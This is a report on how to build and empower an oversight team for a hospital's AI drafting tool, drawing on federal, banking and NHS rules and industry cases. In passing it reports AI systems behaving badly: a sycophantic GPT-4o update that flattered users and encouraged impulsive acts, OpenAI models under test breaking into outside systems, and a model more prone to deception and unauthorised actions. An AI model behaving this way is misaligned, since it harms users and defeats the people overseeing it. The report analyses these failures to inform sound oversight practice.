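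M-25-21, the memorandum that requires federal AI governance boards, has the most detailed membership list of the three, and the only compulsory one. The deputy secretary or an equivalent official chairs the board, and the agency's chief AI officer is vice-chair. Agencies had 90 days to convene a board but could use an existing body. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that such boards already existed under the previous administration.

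| Role | UW Health, in Liao and colleagues | Hussein and colleagues | Federal boards, under M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable executive | Committee reports to existing clinical and informatics leaders | AI executive, at large academic centres | Deputy secretary, as chair |
| Lawyer and privacy officer | Law professor | Legal and ethical experts | Counsel, privacy, civil rights and civil liberties offices |
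| Domain expert | Physicians and academics | Clinical experts | Outside experts, as needed |
| Practitioner | Nurses and physicians | Not separate from clinical experts | Staff who put AI to use in programmes, when relevant |
| Engineers | Data science, informatics and IT | Data scientists and AI developers | IT, cybersecurity, data and statistics offices |
| Independent validator | No separate seat; sub-committees validate | No separate seat; outside validation advised | No separate seat; separate independent review for high-impact uses |
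| People affected | Equity office staff | Patients or target group | Customer experience staff, when relevant |

All three include lawyers and technical staff. Practitioners and the people affected are less well represented. Only Hussein and colleagues' committee has seats for patients, and the other two rely on employees whose job is to consider the people affected. An equity officer might well ask about Spanish-speaking patients, but she would not be the one waiting three days for an answer. The federal list also includes many offices that handle the agency's own obligations, such as budget and counsel. Staff who work with the AI attend only "when relevant", though they would always be relevant for a tool that drafts letters to benefit claimants.

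### Size, chair, training and time

In a one-hour meeting, seven people can each speak for about eight minutes and fifteen people for four. That is a reason to keep the core small and consult others when a proposal needs them, as UW Health does through its sub-committees. The hospital could have seven core members: a chair, a nurse, a doctor from the specialty concerned, a machine-learning engineer, the privacy officer, a validator and a patient. It would call in the security engineer, the contract lawyer and other specialists for particular proposals.

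A senior chair can get a department to answer questions and release staff, but junior members may hesitate to contradict her. At the hospital, the chief medical officer accepts or refuses the residual risk, so it makes sense for someone else, such as the head of patient safety, to chair the group that advises her. The chief medical officer can still attend and speak last.

Cao and colleagues divide clinicians' AI skills into three levels. Every clinician who uses a model should be able to check its output, for instance by comparing a dose in a draft with the patient's record. A smaller group learns to judge how a system performs across different kinds of patients. Only clinicians in governance roles need to know how to set rules for updating, monitoring and withdrawing a system. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou adds skills for governance members generally, such as reading fairness measures and weighing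 a vendor's claim that its system is explainable. She hypothesizes that a lack of such knowledge may have contributed to well-known failures of medical AI. There is no validated test of these skills.

She also points out that the usual questionnaire on digital health skills, which dates from 2006, measures how competent people feel, and that respondents overrate themselves. So the hospital would learn little by asking new members whether they understand language models. It could instead give each of them 20 drafts with planted errors and see which errors they find. The section on checking outputs covers how accurate reviewers need to be.

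All this takes working time. If each of the seven core members spends two hours a month in meetings and three hours reading, that makes 35 hours. If two of them also read the same 200 sent replies at three minutes each, they add 20 hours. The total of 55 hours is about a third of a full-time job and much less than the 167 hours that clinicians spend reading drafts. Cao and colleagues argue that institutions should provide protected time for advanced training. Meetings need protected time too, because a nurse who has to find cover for her shift every month will soon stop coming.

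### Conflicts of interest

M-25-21 gives a chief AI officer two jobs that can conflict. The officer must promote the use of AI across the agency and also set up independent review of high-impact uses before anyone accepts the risk. The same officer may waive required safeguards for a particular system, but must justify the waiver in writing, report it to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days and certify each year that it is still valid. The agency must normally publish a summary. An April 2025 White House fact sheet, quoted by the government technology news outlet MeriTalk, described these officers as "change agents and AI advocates". Even with the checks on waivers, a vice-chair whose success depends on adoption has a reason to want systems to pass review.

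The hospital has smaller versions of the same problem. The outpatient director should present her request and leave before the team decides. The engineer who configured the tool should answer questions about it but not judge the test results. Members should declare consulting fees, research money and shares in the supplier.

The nurse's conflict is easier to overlook. If she works in the outpatient clinics, the director who wants the tool also writes her annual appraisal. The hospital could have somebody else appraise her, or choose a nurse who does similar work in another department.

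### Do mixed teams decide better?

Research on team diversity gives only weak support to the idea that varied membership improves results. Researchers pooled 615 reports, with 2,638 effect sizes, to see how team performance correlates with demographic, job-related and cognitive diversity. The average correlation was positive for all three but below 0.1. A correlation of 0.1 would mean that diversity accounts for 1% of the variation in performance, since $0.1^2 = 0.01$. The researchers looked for conditions under which the link was substantial and found few.

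That average covers many kinds of teams and tasks. A review team is unusual because its members are there to find errors that the others cannot see. The average therefore doesn't justify leaving out the nurse, but it is a reason not to expect much from choosing the right members alone.

Experiments on hidden profiles help to explain the weak result. *Process gains in group decision making* defines a hidden profile as a decision task in which a group could do better than individuals. Each member holds different facts, and the best choice becomes clear only when they combine them. In the original experiment, published in 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups picked the best candidate. When the experimenters scattered that candidate's strengths among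 the members, only 18% did, although each group together still held the same facts.

Later experiments found the same pattern. Lu and colleagues pooled 65 of them in 2012 and found that groups with scattered information were about eight times less likely to reach the best answer than groups in which every member had all the information. *Quality of group decisions by board members*, which tested for the effect in board members, repeats the meta-analysis's explanation that groups often fail to share what only one specialist knows and tend to stay with the option most members preferred before the discussion.

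The hospital's team could easily face a hidden profile. Suppose all seven core members have read the director's request, which lists three benefits, and each also knows of one serious drawback that nobody else has heard of. Each member sees three reasons to approve and one to refuse, and so leans towards approval, even though the team as a whole knows of seven reasons to refuse. If the chair opens the meeting by asking for first impressions, she will hear seven people in favour, and the drawbacks may never come up.

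### Rules for the meeting

One remedy is for members to write down what they know, but not their verdicts, before anyone speaks. Other hidden-profile research suggests that people who have already settled on a preference find it harder to use facts that point the other way, and writing down a verdict early could make that worse. At the hospital, members should first list the hazards they see, the evidence for each, and what they could not check. The chair collects the notes and starts the discussion with points that only one person raised. Members write their verdicts, with reasons, after the discussion, and the chief medical officer gives her view last.

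These rules come from laboratory experiments in which the experimenter knew the right answer and could divide the facts neatly among the participants. A real committee also has to argue about whether a hazard matters, and the experiments do not show that written notes reduce harm from AI. But writing the notes takes only about half an hour per member, which is worthwhile if it brings even one of the seven drawbacks to the group's attention.

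Some organisations appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the favoured option whatever she thinks of it. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups that used devil's advocacy made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but they also had more personal friction, which might make a decision harder to carry out. Similar experiments suggest that the benefit may shrink when the hidden profile is stronger. One likely reason is that an advocate can argue only from facts she has. If nobody has told her about the new layout of the clinic notes, she cannot object to it.

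Sincere dissent seems to work better than assigned dissent. In experiments that Charlan Nemeth and colleagues published in 2001, people produced more and better solutions when someone really disagreed with them than when someone played devil's advocate. A chair can't order sincere disagreement, but she can ask for it before the team settles on a verdict, and appoint a devil's advocate only if nobody disagrees. She should also keep the argument focused on the proposal. Pooled studies of team conflict link every kind, including disagreement about the task itself, with worse average performance, although the link for task disagreements varies considerably between settings.

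### Meta's chatbot standards

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that defined the behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* includes the full articles. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved these standards. The standards allowed chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. They also allowed a chatbot to tell someone that advanced colon cancer is typically treated with healing crystals, because no company policy required information to be accurate.

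Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company should never have allowed such conversations with children. He said the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that Meta had removed them, and he acknowledged that its enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta did not change the provisions that let chatbots give false information or engage in romantic role-play with adults.

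The approvers, who included lawyers, engineers and an ethicist, look much like a recommended committee. Reuters' list does not mention a child-safety specialist, a doctor or a parent, so one explanation for the approval is that the wrong people reviewed the document. A parent could have objected to the passage about children without any training in AI. The document's length may also have mattered, since someone can approve 200 pages of rules without considering every example.

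Evidence from a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general suggests a different explanation. The state alleges that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, overrode his safety staff. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes internal messages from early 2024, in which Meta's head of child safety policy called it indefensible to create romantic chatbots with under-age personas for adults. Meta's global head of safety agreed that staff should push to block them. Another employee wrote that colleagues had "pushed hard" for parental controls, but that the managers of the AI products had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg.

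Meta calls this a selective and inaccurate picture. The cited documents include nothing that Zuckerberg wrote. According to Stone, they show him directing that younger users not have access to explicit chatbots and that adults not be able to create under-age ones for romance. In January 2026 Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI companions until it had a new version. The New Mexico Department of Justice later won a judgment in the case, which it puts at $942 million. Its claims covered the safety of Meta's platforms much more broadly, so the judgment does not settle what happened over the chatbots.

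The messages also concern product decisions in 2024 and do not show whether anyone objected to the standards document itself. They do show that some Meta employees saw the danger and wrote it down. If the state's account is right, adding those people to the approving group would have changed little unless they also had decision rights. The hospital's nurse would be in the same position if the outpatient director could ignore her. The hospital should at least record who objected to an approval and why, so that an auditor investigating a bad approval can tell whether the team lacked the right person or overruled her.

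## What authority does the team need?

An oversight team needs the authority to block a tool's launch, and to have the tool switched off the same day if it starts to harm people. Few oversight bodies have had that much authority. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes the choices a company faces when it sets up such a board, including whether the board's decisions bind the company and who can override them. Of the boards covered, only Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on posts on Facebook and Instagram, could make binding decisions. The paper is about companies that develop the most advanced AI, but most of its options would also suit a hospital.

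### From advice to stop power

The person in charge can ignore a team that has only advisory power. She doesn't have to overrule its advice, so an ignored warning may be recorded only in the team's own notes. Axon, which makes tasers, had an ethics board of eleven outside members. In 2022 the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board, and nine members publicly resigned. Schuett and colleagues list resignation as one way a board without legal power can put pressure on a company. But a nurse is unlikely to give up her job to object to a drafting tool.

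Requiring the manager to respond gives the team a little more authority. The manager can still reject the team's recommendation, but must give reasons in writing by a fixed date. If the hospital's team recommends excluding medication questions, the outpatient director might have ten working days to accept or explain why not. If she rejects it, her answer records the override, and an auditor can later compare it with what happened. The weakness is that even a poor reason, such as "we need this by October", meets the requirement.

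A launch gate keeps a tool off until someone records an approval, so the people who want to launch it have to show that it is safe enough. Before the Challenger shuttle launch, managers instead pressed the engineers who objected to prove that it was unsafe. If the outpatient director can approve her own project, the gate adds paperwork but no independent check. Bypassing the gate should require a written exception from someone more senior.

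A veto makes the team's refusal final unless a named higher body reverses it. The hospital needs a gate as well as a veto, because without a gate, a project the team never hears about goes ahead. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a company's directors could be allowed to override its ethics board if they reach the same voting majority. Under that rule, if five of the hospital team's seven core members (71%) voted to refuse a tool, a governing board of twelve would need nine votes to reverse the refusal, since eight is only 67%.

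They propose this rule for an outside body with a contract, where ignoring a decision leads, at worst, to legal liability for breach of contract. An internal team's decisions are very hard to make legally binding, and senior managers can usually disband the team. The hospital's governing board should therefore approve the team's charter itself, so that no manager can remove one of the team's powers the week before a launch.

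Stop power is the authority to suspend a system already in use. Overruling a suspension restarts the system, so it should take more than a phone call from the department that wants it back. Schuett and colleagues warn that a board that can meet only at the company's request cannot respond to an emergency, and that a high quorum or a demanding majority can bias a board towards inaction. When too few members turn up to vote, a tool awaiting approval stays off, but one facing suspension keeps running. The hospital should therefore require a majority to approve a tool but only one person to suspend it.

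Every override should be recorded in a dated note that states what the team found, who overruled it and why, what extra safeguards apply, and when the exception ends. The end date stops a single exception from becoming routine. Internal audit and the governing board should each get a copy of the note. US federal agencies already do much of this when a chief AI officer waives a safeguard.

### Who decides what at the hospital

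| Decision | Who may make it | Who can overrule it | What goes on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a launch or a major change | Oversight team, by majority, with at least five of seven core members present | Governing board, by at least the same share of votes | Test results, votes, objections |
| Attach conditions | Oversight team | Chief medical officer, who may postpone a condition once, for up to 30 days | Reason, new date, temporary safeguard |
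| Suspend | Any core member, the service manager, the clinical manager on call or the chief medical officer, immediately | Oversight team, which reviews the suspension within two working days | Time, cause, who did it |
| Restart | Oversight team, with the chief medical officer's signature | Governing board, which may keep the tool off | Cause, repair, new test results |
| Accept residual risk | Chief medical officer | Governing board, which may refuse a risk that she accepted | The risk, her reasons, the date she must review it |

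The outpatient director can ask for any of these decisions but can't make them. The chief medical officer can't launch a tool that the team has refused. She would have to take the case to the governing board, which would see the team's reasons along with hers.

If one person can suspend the tool, some suspensions will prove unnecessary. These do little harm, because clinicians can write their own replies for two days, as they did before. But if a model sorted incoming messages by urgency and the staff who used to sort them had moved to other work, switching it off could leave a patient with chest pain waiting. When people depend on a tool for safety, the team should approve a fallback before launch and check that the fallback works.

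### Effective challenge

A team can have all these powers on paper and still change nothing. The Federal Reserve and OCC, which regulate American banks, addressed this problem in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7, 2011). In their view, effective challenge, meaning informed critical review that can bring about change, depends on incentives, competence and influence.

Incentives are the reviewers' reasons to look closely and report what they find. The regulators expected these to be stronger when reviewers work apart from the people who build the model, and when pay and workplace culture support their work. They suggested appraising reviewers on how good, critical and unbiased their reviews are. A hospital analyst whose bonus depends on launching three AI tools this year has a reason to overlook faults. Paying her for each fault she finds would be no better, since she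 could fill a report with trivial ones.

Competence includes technical skill and familiarity with the work the model supports, which is why the hospital's team included both an engineer and a nurse.

A team's influence comes from explicit authority, standing in the organisation and support from senior managers. The Federal Reserve and OCC suggested testing for it by checking whether there is "a pattern of actual instances" in which a bank changed a model, or its use of one, because of validation. The hospital could run the same test on itself. If the team attached 20 conditions last year and departments met three of them on time, it has little influence, whatever authority its charter grants. It is harder to judge a team that rarely demands changes, because the team may be timid or departments may have learned to fix problems before they apply. Someone would have to read the files to find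 out which.

The regulators also explained why a bank shouldn't rely on a model's users alone to challenge it. Users focus on whatever affects their own results and are less likely to question an error that works in their favour. Similarly, clinicians who get home earlier because the drafts are short have little reason to complain about missing warnings.

SR 26-2, the 2026 replacement, keeps the term and still calls for expertise, independence and influence, but it drops most of the provisions that turned these qualities into specific powers. Under the 2011 guidance, validators were to have explicit authority to challenge developers and escalate their findings, and risk-control staff were to have authority to restrict a model's use. The 2011 guidance also suggested a deadline for finishing validation if a bank started using a model before validation was complete. The 2026 text still suggests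 limits on such early use but mentions no deadline, and it no longer discusses reviewers' pay. Neither version binds the hospital, and the older one is the better basis for its charter because it is more specific about who can do what.

### Money, evidence and protection

Under the 2011 guidance, validators should report to someone with enough stature to get problems fixed promptly. The chair of the hospital's team could report to the chief medical officer day to day and have the right to go to the governing board without permission.

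Being able to raise concerns with the board doesn't guarantee that the company will act on them. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who said that staff had raised security concerns with OpenAI's top leaders and board. The staff feared that outsiders, including foreign governments, could easily obtain the company's technology. Some believed that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. Elana Widmann, a spokeswoman for OpenAI, replied that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the programme "identifying risks and responding decisively". One source said that in August 2026 a senior executive had moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. If the sources are right, staff had been able to raise concerns with top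 leaders for years before the company made a change that large.

The way a team is funded can also weaken it. Schuett and colleagues point out that a company that pays its ethics board directly can use the payments as leverage. Meta pays its Oversight Board's budget of $20 million a year into a trust several years in advance, which makes it harder to cut the money after an unwelcome ruling. The hospital's team needs far less, mainly the 55 staff hours a month estimated earlier and some money for outside testers. The governing board should fix the amount for the whole year, and departments that apply for approval should not be able to reduce it.

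The team also needs evidence beyond what the applicant selects. Schuett and colleagues say that a company may withhold facts from its reviewers, deliver them late or bury them in long documents. They recommend comparing several sources, because managers' reports may be too positive and whistleblowers' too negative. They expect internal audit and outside assessors to be the most objective. The hospital's team should be able to draw its own sample from the message logs and read patients' complaints and the supplier's change notices directly. The supplier may hold some of the logs, so the hospital's lawyer has to secure access to them before the hospital signs the contract.

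People who object need protection, particularly when they are employees. Schuett and colleagues would allow a member to be removed only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as breaking the code of conduct, and never for how she decided a case. They also suggest that an ethics board could be a contact point for whistleblowers, such as an engineer whose boss threatens to fire him if he speaks up about a severe flaw he has found. They call this promising but delicate, because it works only if staff know about it and trust the board, and a mishandled case could make things worse. At the hospital, the nurse could serve a fixed term, and her written objections could go to the chief medical officer unedited. Anyone with a complaint about the team's chair would take it to internal audit.

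Finally, managers need a deadline for answering an objection, or they can defeat it by waiting. The hospital might give the service manager five working days to answer a concern. If she doesn't answer, or her answer doesn't satisfy the team, the chair takes the concern to the chief medical officer, who has five more working days, and then to the governing board. A proposed tool stays off in the meantime. If the tool is already in use, the team decides on the first day whether to suspend it during the discussion, and the team hears about any injury to a patient the same day.

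### How objections fared at OpenAI and Microsoft

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the decision to release it. The update did well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which none of OpenAI's launch tests measured. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and user feedback than to the testers' unease and released the update, which it later said was "the wrong call".

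OpenAI's testers were competent but had too little influence. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, while results on problems such as deception and invented facts were used mainly to track progress. A tester's doubt about the model's personality was therefore only advice. OpenAI was much better at withdrawing the model than at delaying its launch. The rollout finished on a Friday, and by Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a full rollback to the old version that took about 24 hours.

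Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* judged the release premature and contrasted the missing test with OpenAI's public promise of "rigorous measurement". After the rollback, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even on testers' impressions alone and even when user trials look good. This brings testers' advice close to having the power to block a launch. The company did not say who would weigh the testers' impressions or who could overrule them, so outsiders can't easily check whether it keeps the promise.

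Two OpenAI employees' warning to top executives became public in September 2026. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, reports that they had emailed the executives because they thought the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures. Months later, OpenAI models under test broke into other organisations' systems. According to an AI-generated summary in the Straits Times' reprint under the same title (2026), OpenAI replied that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

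The employees did get a response, so a rule that required only a response would have changed nothing, though the emails don't prove that closer monitoring would have prevented the break-ins. Requiring approval only before launch wouldn't have helped either, because the danger arose during testing. An organisation that tests agents with access to real systems needs to require approval before the test as well as before the launch. If the hospital's model would book real appointments during a trial, for example, the team would need to approve the trial first.

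OpenAI also had an opportunity to stop. Drawing on the company's own technical report, Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity about three weeks before the most serious events. The people on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The staff on call apparently had the authority to stop the test but judged they didn't need to. The hospital could make that judgement easier by writing down in advance what would trigger a suspension. For instance, if two replies with a wrong dose reach patients in one week, whoever is on call suspends the tool, and the team discusses the cause afterwards.

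That same September, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces new safety pressures* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, which the company had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, adds that the model was more prone to deception than earlier models and had scored poorly on tests of whether it behaved as intended. The decision had a commercial cost, since the company gave up a planned October release and announced this the day before its annual developer conference.

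This looks like the 2025 promise at work, but the decision was easier than in 2025, when the measurements were good and only the testers had doubts. In 2026 the measurements were bad too. OpenAI was also under heavy public pressure and had paused training of its most advanced models the week before. Executives who want to withhold a model can do so without giving anyone a veto, and Jain hasn't said publicly whether they could have overruled her. Jackson gives the company credit but objects that it made the decision alone. Some users were already promising to switch to a competitor's models, and the next company in this position may decide differently. Jackson wants governments to assess such models before release, and no internal team, however strong, can replace that outside check.

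The last case concerns the Deployment Safety Board, through which Microsoft and OpenAI were to jointly review new models before release. In a 2024 New York Times article that ran in the NZ Herald, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo discussed a version of the Bing search engine that Microsoft tested in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained the then-unreleased GPT-4. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft ran the test without the board's approval. By his account, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release. Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw at first said that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model.

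If Kokotajlo's second-hand account is right, people could bypass the board's approval, and the board didn't use its power to stop a deployment. An organisation can fix the first problem more reliably with technology than with policy. The hospital's IT department could refuse to connect any model to patients' messages until the approval appears in the log, so a department in a hurry would have no working tool to launch.

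### Delay and diluted responsibility

Managers often object, with some reason, that a veto slows everything down. If the hospital's tool saves 30 seconds a message and handles 10,000 messages a month, clinicians lose about 167 hours during a two-month review. Delay can also harm patients. If 100 drafts a month omit a needed warning and a change to the instructions would halve that number, holding the change for six weeks lets through 75 more bad drafts. Reviewing repairs as slowly as new tools will therefore cause some of the harm the team is meant to prevent.

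The usual remedy is tiered review. At the hospital, the service manager could correct a misspelt clinic name on her own and note it in the log. Two team members could review a change to the instructions within three working days. Only new uses, new models and new kinds of patient would go to the full team. Bank regulators used a similar approach. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), which adopts the 2011 text, generally does not apply to banks with under $1 billion in assets unless their use of models is significant, complex or risky.

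Tiers fail when people sort changes by their apparent size. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle, and later concluded that no launch is small. The hospital should sort changes by the worst thing that could plausibly go wrong. Under that rule, a one-line instruction to keep drafts short would get a review, because the model might then leave out advice on when to call a doctor. Someone also has to check a sample of the changes that departments put in the lowest tier, since every department has a reason to call its own changes minor.

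Time limits address the same complaint, but their effect depends on what happens when time runs out. If an unanswered application counts as approved, a department can get approval by sending 300 pages the day before a holiday. If it counts as refused, the team has no reason to hurry. The hospital could give the full team 30 days from receiving a complete file. After that, the application would go to the chief medical officer, who would have to either grant the team a short extension and explain why, or send the case to the governing board. The tool would stay off until someone decided on the application.

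Reviewers need a minimum amount of time as well as a maximum. According to a 2024 Washington Post report in the Sun Journal, OpenAI did its safety evaluations of the original GPT-4o in a single week before launch. A member of the company's preparedness team said the week was enough to complete the tests but called the timing "squeezed" and said the company was rethinking its approach. Spokeswoman Lindsey Held said OpenAI "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch was stressful. The 30-day limit doesn't help the hospital's team if the director has already told every clinic that the tool will arrive in ten days.

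The objection about responsibility is harder to answer. Schuett and colleagues warn that other staff who rely on an ethics board might assess risks less thoroughly, which would be especially dangerous if the board could do only a superficial check. They think clear expectations and suitable incentives would reduce the problem but offer no measurements. The Federal Reserve and OCC left business units generally responsible for the model risk in their own plans, even after an independent review.

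The hospital can do the same by having each person sign for something different. The outpatient director signs that her description of the tool is complete and that clinicians will have time to read the drafts. The team signs that the test results meet the limits it set beforehand, and the chief medical officer signs that the remaining risk is worth taking. One person's signature doesn't excuse another's failure. If a patient later receives a wrong dose, the director is still responsible if it happened because she filled the afternoon with extra appointments, and so is the team if it never tested messages about doses.

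## How does the team judge which harms matter before launch?

A team that can refuse a tool needs to know which harms would justify a refusal. The pre-launch assessment has seven steps, and each should produce a document that an auditor or a new team member can check later.

| Step | What the hospital's team works out | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the intended use | Who uses the tool, on which messages, and what happens to the output | Statement of intended use, with a workflow diagram |
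| Sort it into a risk tier | How thorough the review must be | Tier record, with the reason |
| Identify hazards | How the tool could cause harm | Hazard log, first version |
| Rate them | How bad each harm is and how often it might happen | Ratings in the log, with the evidence for each |
| Choose safeguards | What to change, and who will do it | Safeguard plan, with an owner and a test for each |
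| Rate what remains | How much harm is still likely | Residual-risk statement |
| Decide | Approve, approve with conditions, or refuse | Decision record |

The steps overlap in practice. Stanford Health Care, which piloted the GPT-4 drafts described earlier, requires a FURM (fair, useful and reliable models) assessment of every AI system proposed for deployment there. In *Standing on FURM ground*, Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues (2024) describe the assessment as a series of stages, but they sometimes worked on several parts at once and went back when new questions arose.

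### The intended use and its tier

"Drafting replies to patients" is too vague to assess. A usable statement for the hospital would be that the model drafts replies to messages in English from adult patients about results, medicines and forms, and that a clinician reads, corrects and sends each reply. The statement should also list what the tool is not for, such as answering messages a relative sends on a patient's behalf.

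Stanford's assessors draw a workflow diagram that marks each point where the model's output leads to an action. At the hospital, such a diagram would show that the software sorts each message before any clinician sees it. The rule that a clinician reads every draft therefore does not protect against the software putting a message in the wrong queue.

The team should also ask whether the job needs a language model. *Responsible Innovation* (Tavasoli, Sharbaf and Madani, 2025) makes this the first of six decisions for banks, because simpler rule-based software is often cheaper, more consistent and easier to audit. It also suggests combining the two. The hospital could answer requests for a form with a fixed template, which can't produce a made-up dose, and use the model only for messages that need a free-text reply.

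The hospital could sort new tools into three tiers, much as it sorts changes to existing ones. A manager would register a tool without a review if its mistakes would only waste staff time, such as one that drafts the staff newsletter. Two team members would review a tool whose mistakes could inconvenience a patient but not injure them. The full team would review any tool whose mistakes could plausibly injure someone, keep them from care or expose private information.

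The drafting tool belongs in the top tier even though a clinician reads each draft. The team should assign the tier before it considers any safeguards. Otherwise, a director could get a light review by promising a safeguard that nobody has tested.

### Finding the hazards

The best way to start is to watch someone do the work. In a walk-through, the nurse answers a batch of real messages while a colleague stops her at each step and asks what could go wrong. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* lists several methods for this, including the structured what-if technique, in which a group goes through a process using prepared "what if" questions. For example, the group might ask what happens if a new blood result arrives after the model has drafted a reply but before anyone sends it. The nurse might answer that drafts often sit overnight, so a reply sent at eight in the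 morning could miss a result from seven. An engineer who tested the model on stored messages would not see this problem, because stored records don't change.

Incident records add hazards that nobody in the room would think of, although they include only failures that somebody noticed. The hospital should read its own complaints and near misses from before the tool existed, as well as reports from elsewhere. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) describes an error in how software mapped medical codes for QRISK2, a British calculator of heart risk. Clinicians had to review patients who had been wrongly scored over seven years. The hospital's model also depends on software that turns coded records into text, so its log should include the same fault.

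In red teaming, people try to make the system fail. They might give the model a record with two conflicting doses, or write as a patient who insists that her doctor agreed to double her tablets. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* sorts medical hallucinations into seven types, including outdated facts, distortion of the information supplied, unsafe recommendations and failure to follow instructions. A red team can use these types as a checklist. The team should work on a separate copy of the system. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* warns that early testing inside a live records system can damage the data.

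Red teaming shows that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens. About half of the 260 test prompts in *Addressing benchmarking gaps* had always made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 hallucinate, so the prompts help find weaknesses but can't be used to estimate the error rate on ordinary messages.

Finally, the team can compare its list with a general one. NIST's generative AI profile, a 2024 companion to its voluntary risk framework, lists twelve risks. Six of them clearly apply to the hospital:

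- confabulation, NIST's word for confident false output
- data privacy
- information security
- harmful bias
- human-AI configuration, which includes automation bias
- value chain and component integration, meaning faults that come in with suppliers' parts

The other six include help with making chemical or biological weapons, obscene content, and environmental impact. The hospital can dismiss most of these, but it should write a sentence explaining why for each. A general list leaves out local facts, such as that the team's clinic doesn't answer the phone at weekends, so it works better as a check at the end than as a starting point.

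### What to ask the supplier

The hospital can't inspect the model's weights, so part of its evidence has to come from the supplier. It should ask for that evidence before it signs the contract, while it can still choose another supplier.

| Request | Why the hospital needs it | If the supplier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version of the model, and every company that handles the messages | To know what it is testing and who can read patients' data | Don't buy |
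| Test results on similar messages, by patient group | To see where its own tests must be most thorough | Test those groups itself, or exclude them |
| Known failures and past incidents | To add them to the hazard log | Ask other customers, and do more red teaming |
| The supplier's own hazard log | To see which safeguards it expects the hospital to provide | Offer to read it under a confidentiality agreement |
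| Notice of changes, with time to retest | To avoid running a model that nobody there has validated | Don't connect the tool unless the hospital can stay on a fixed version |
| Logs of what the model received and wrote | To investigate harm | Keep its own copies, or don't buy |
| Training data and weights | Rarely needed for this use | Accept the refusal |

A developer can reasonably refuse to share its weights, since they have commercial value and few hospitals could learn much from them. But a supplier that has test results loses little by showing them in confidence, and one that doesn't have them should say so. When information is missing for any reason, the hospital should write "unknown" in the log and rate the hazard at its worst plausible level until its own tests justify a lower rating.

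The contract with a cloud supplier matters as much as the model's answers. Tavasoli and colleagues want it to cover security standards, where the data may be stored and what happens if the service fails. The hospital should also have it state how much notice the supplier must give before making changes, because a salesperson's promise will be hard to enforce two years later.

A standard questionnaire saves both sides work. The National Health Service (NHS) in England uses the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, which it updated in February 2026. According to NHS Innovation Service's *Updated NHS England Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC) form and guidance*, the new form has 25% fewer questions, mainly because NHS England removed those that other checks already covered. HTN's *Digital technology assessment criteria refreshed to create simpler more trusted pathway* (2026) reports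 that NHS England expects to change the form again after reviewing its clinical safety standards.

### The NHS clinical safety standards

Those standards divide the assessment between the manufacturer and the hospital. Under DCB0129, the manufacturer of a health IT system assesses the clinical risks of its design. Under DCB0160, the organisation that deploys the system assesses the risks of using it in its own setting. A clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in digital safety, leads each assessment. Each assessment produces a safety case report, which sets out the argument and evidence that the system is safe enough. A manufacturer can reuse one DCB0129 report for all its customers, but each hospital has to write its own report under DCB0160.

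The current versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160 date from 2018. NHS England calls them mandatory, though the legal duty on NHS bodies is still only to "have regard to" them. After changes to the law in 2025 and 2026, a future version could oblige both NHS bodies and IT suppliers to comply. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* (2026), a public consultation on what to revise, ran from 29 June to 11 September. In its supporting information, NHS England acknowledges that the present standards do not adequately address AI. All 11 of its focus groups had named AI governance as a gap, and many participants wanted tiers like those for medical devices.

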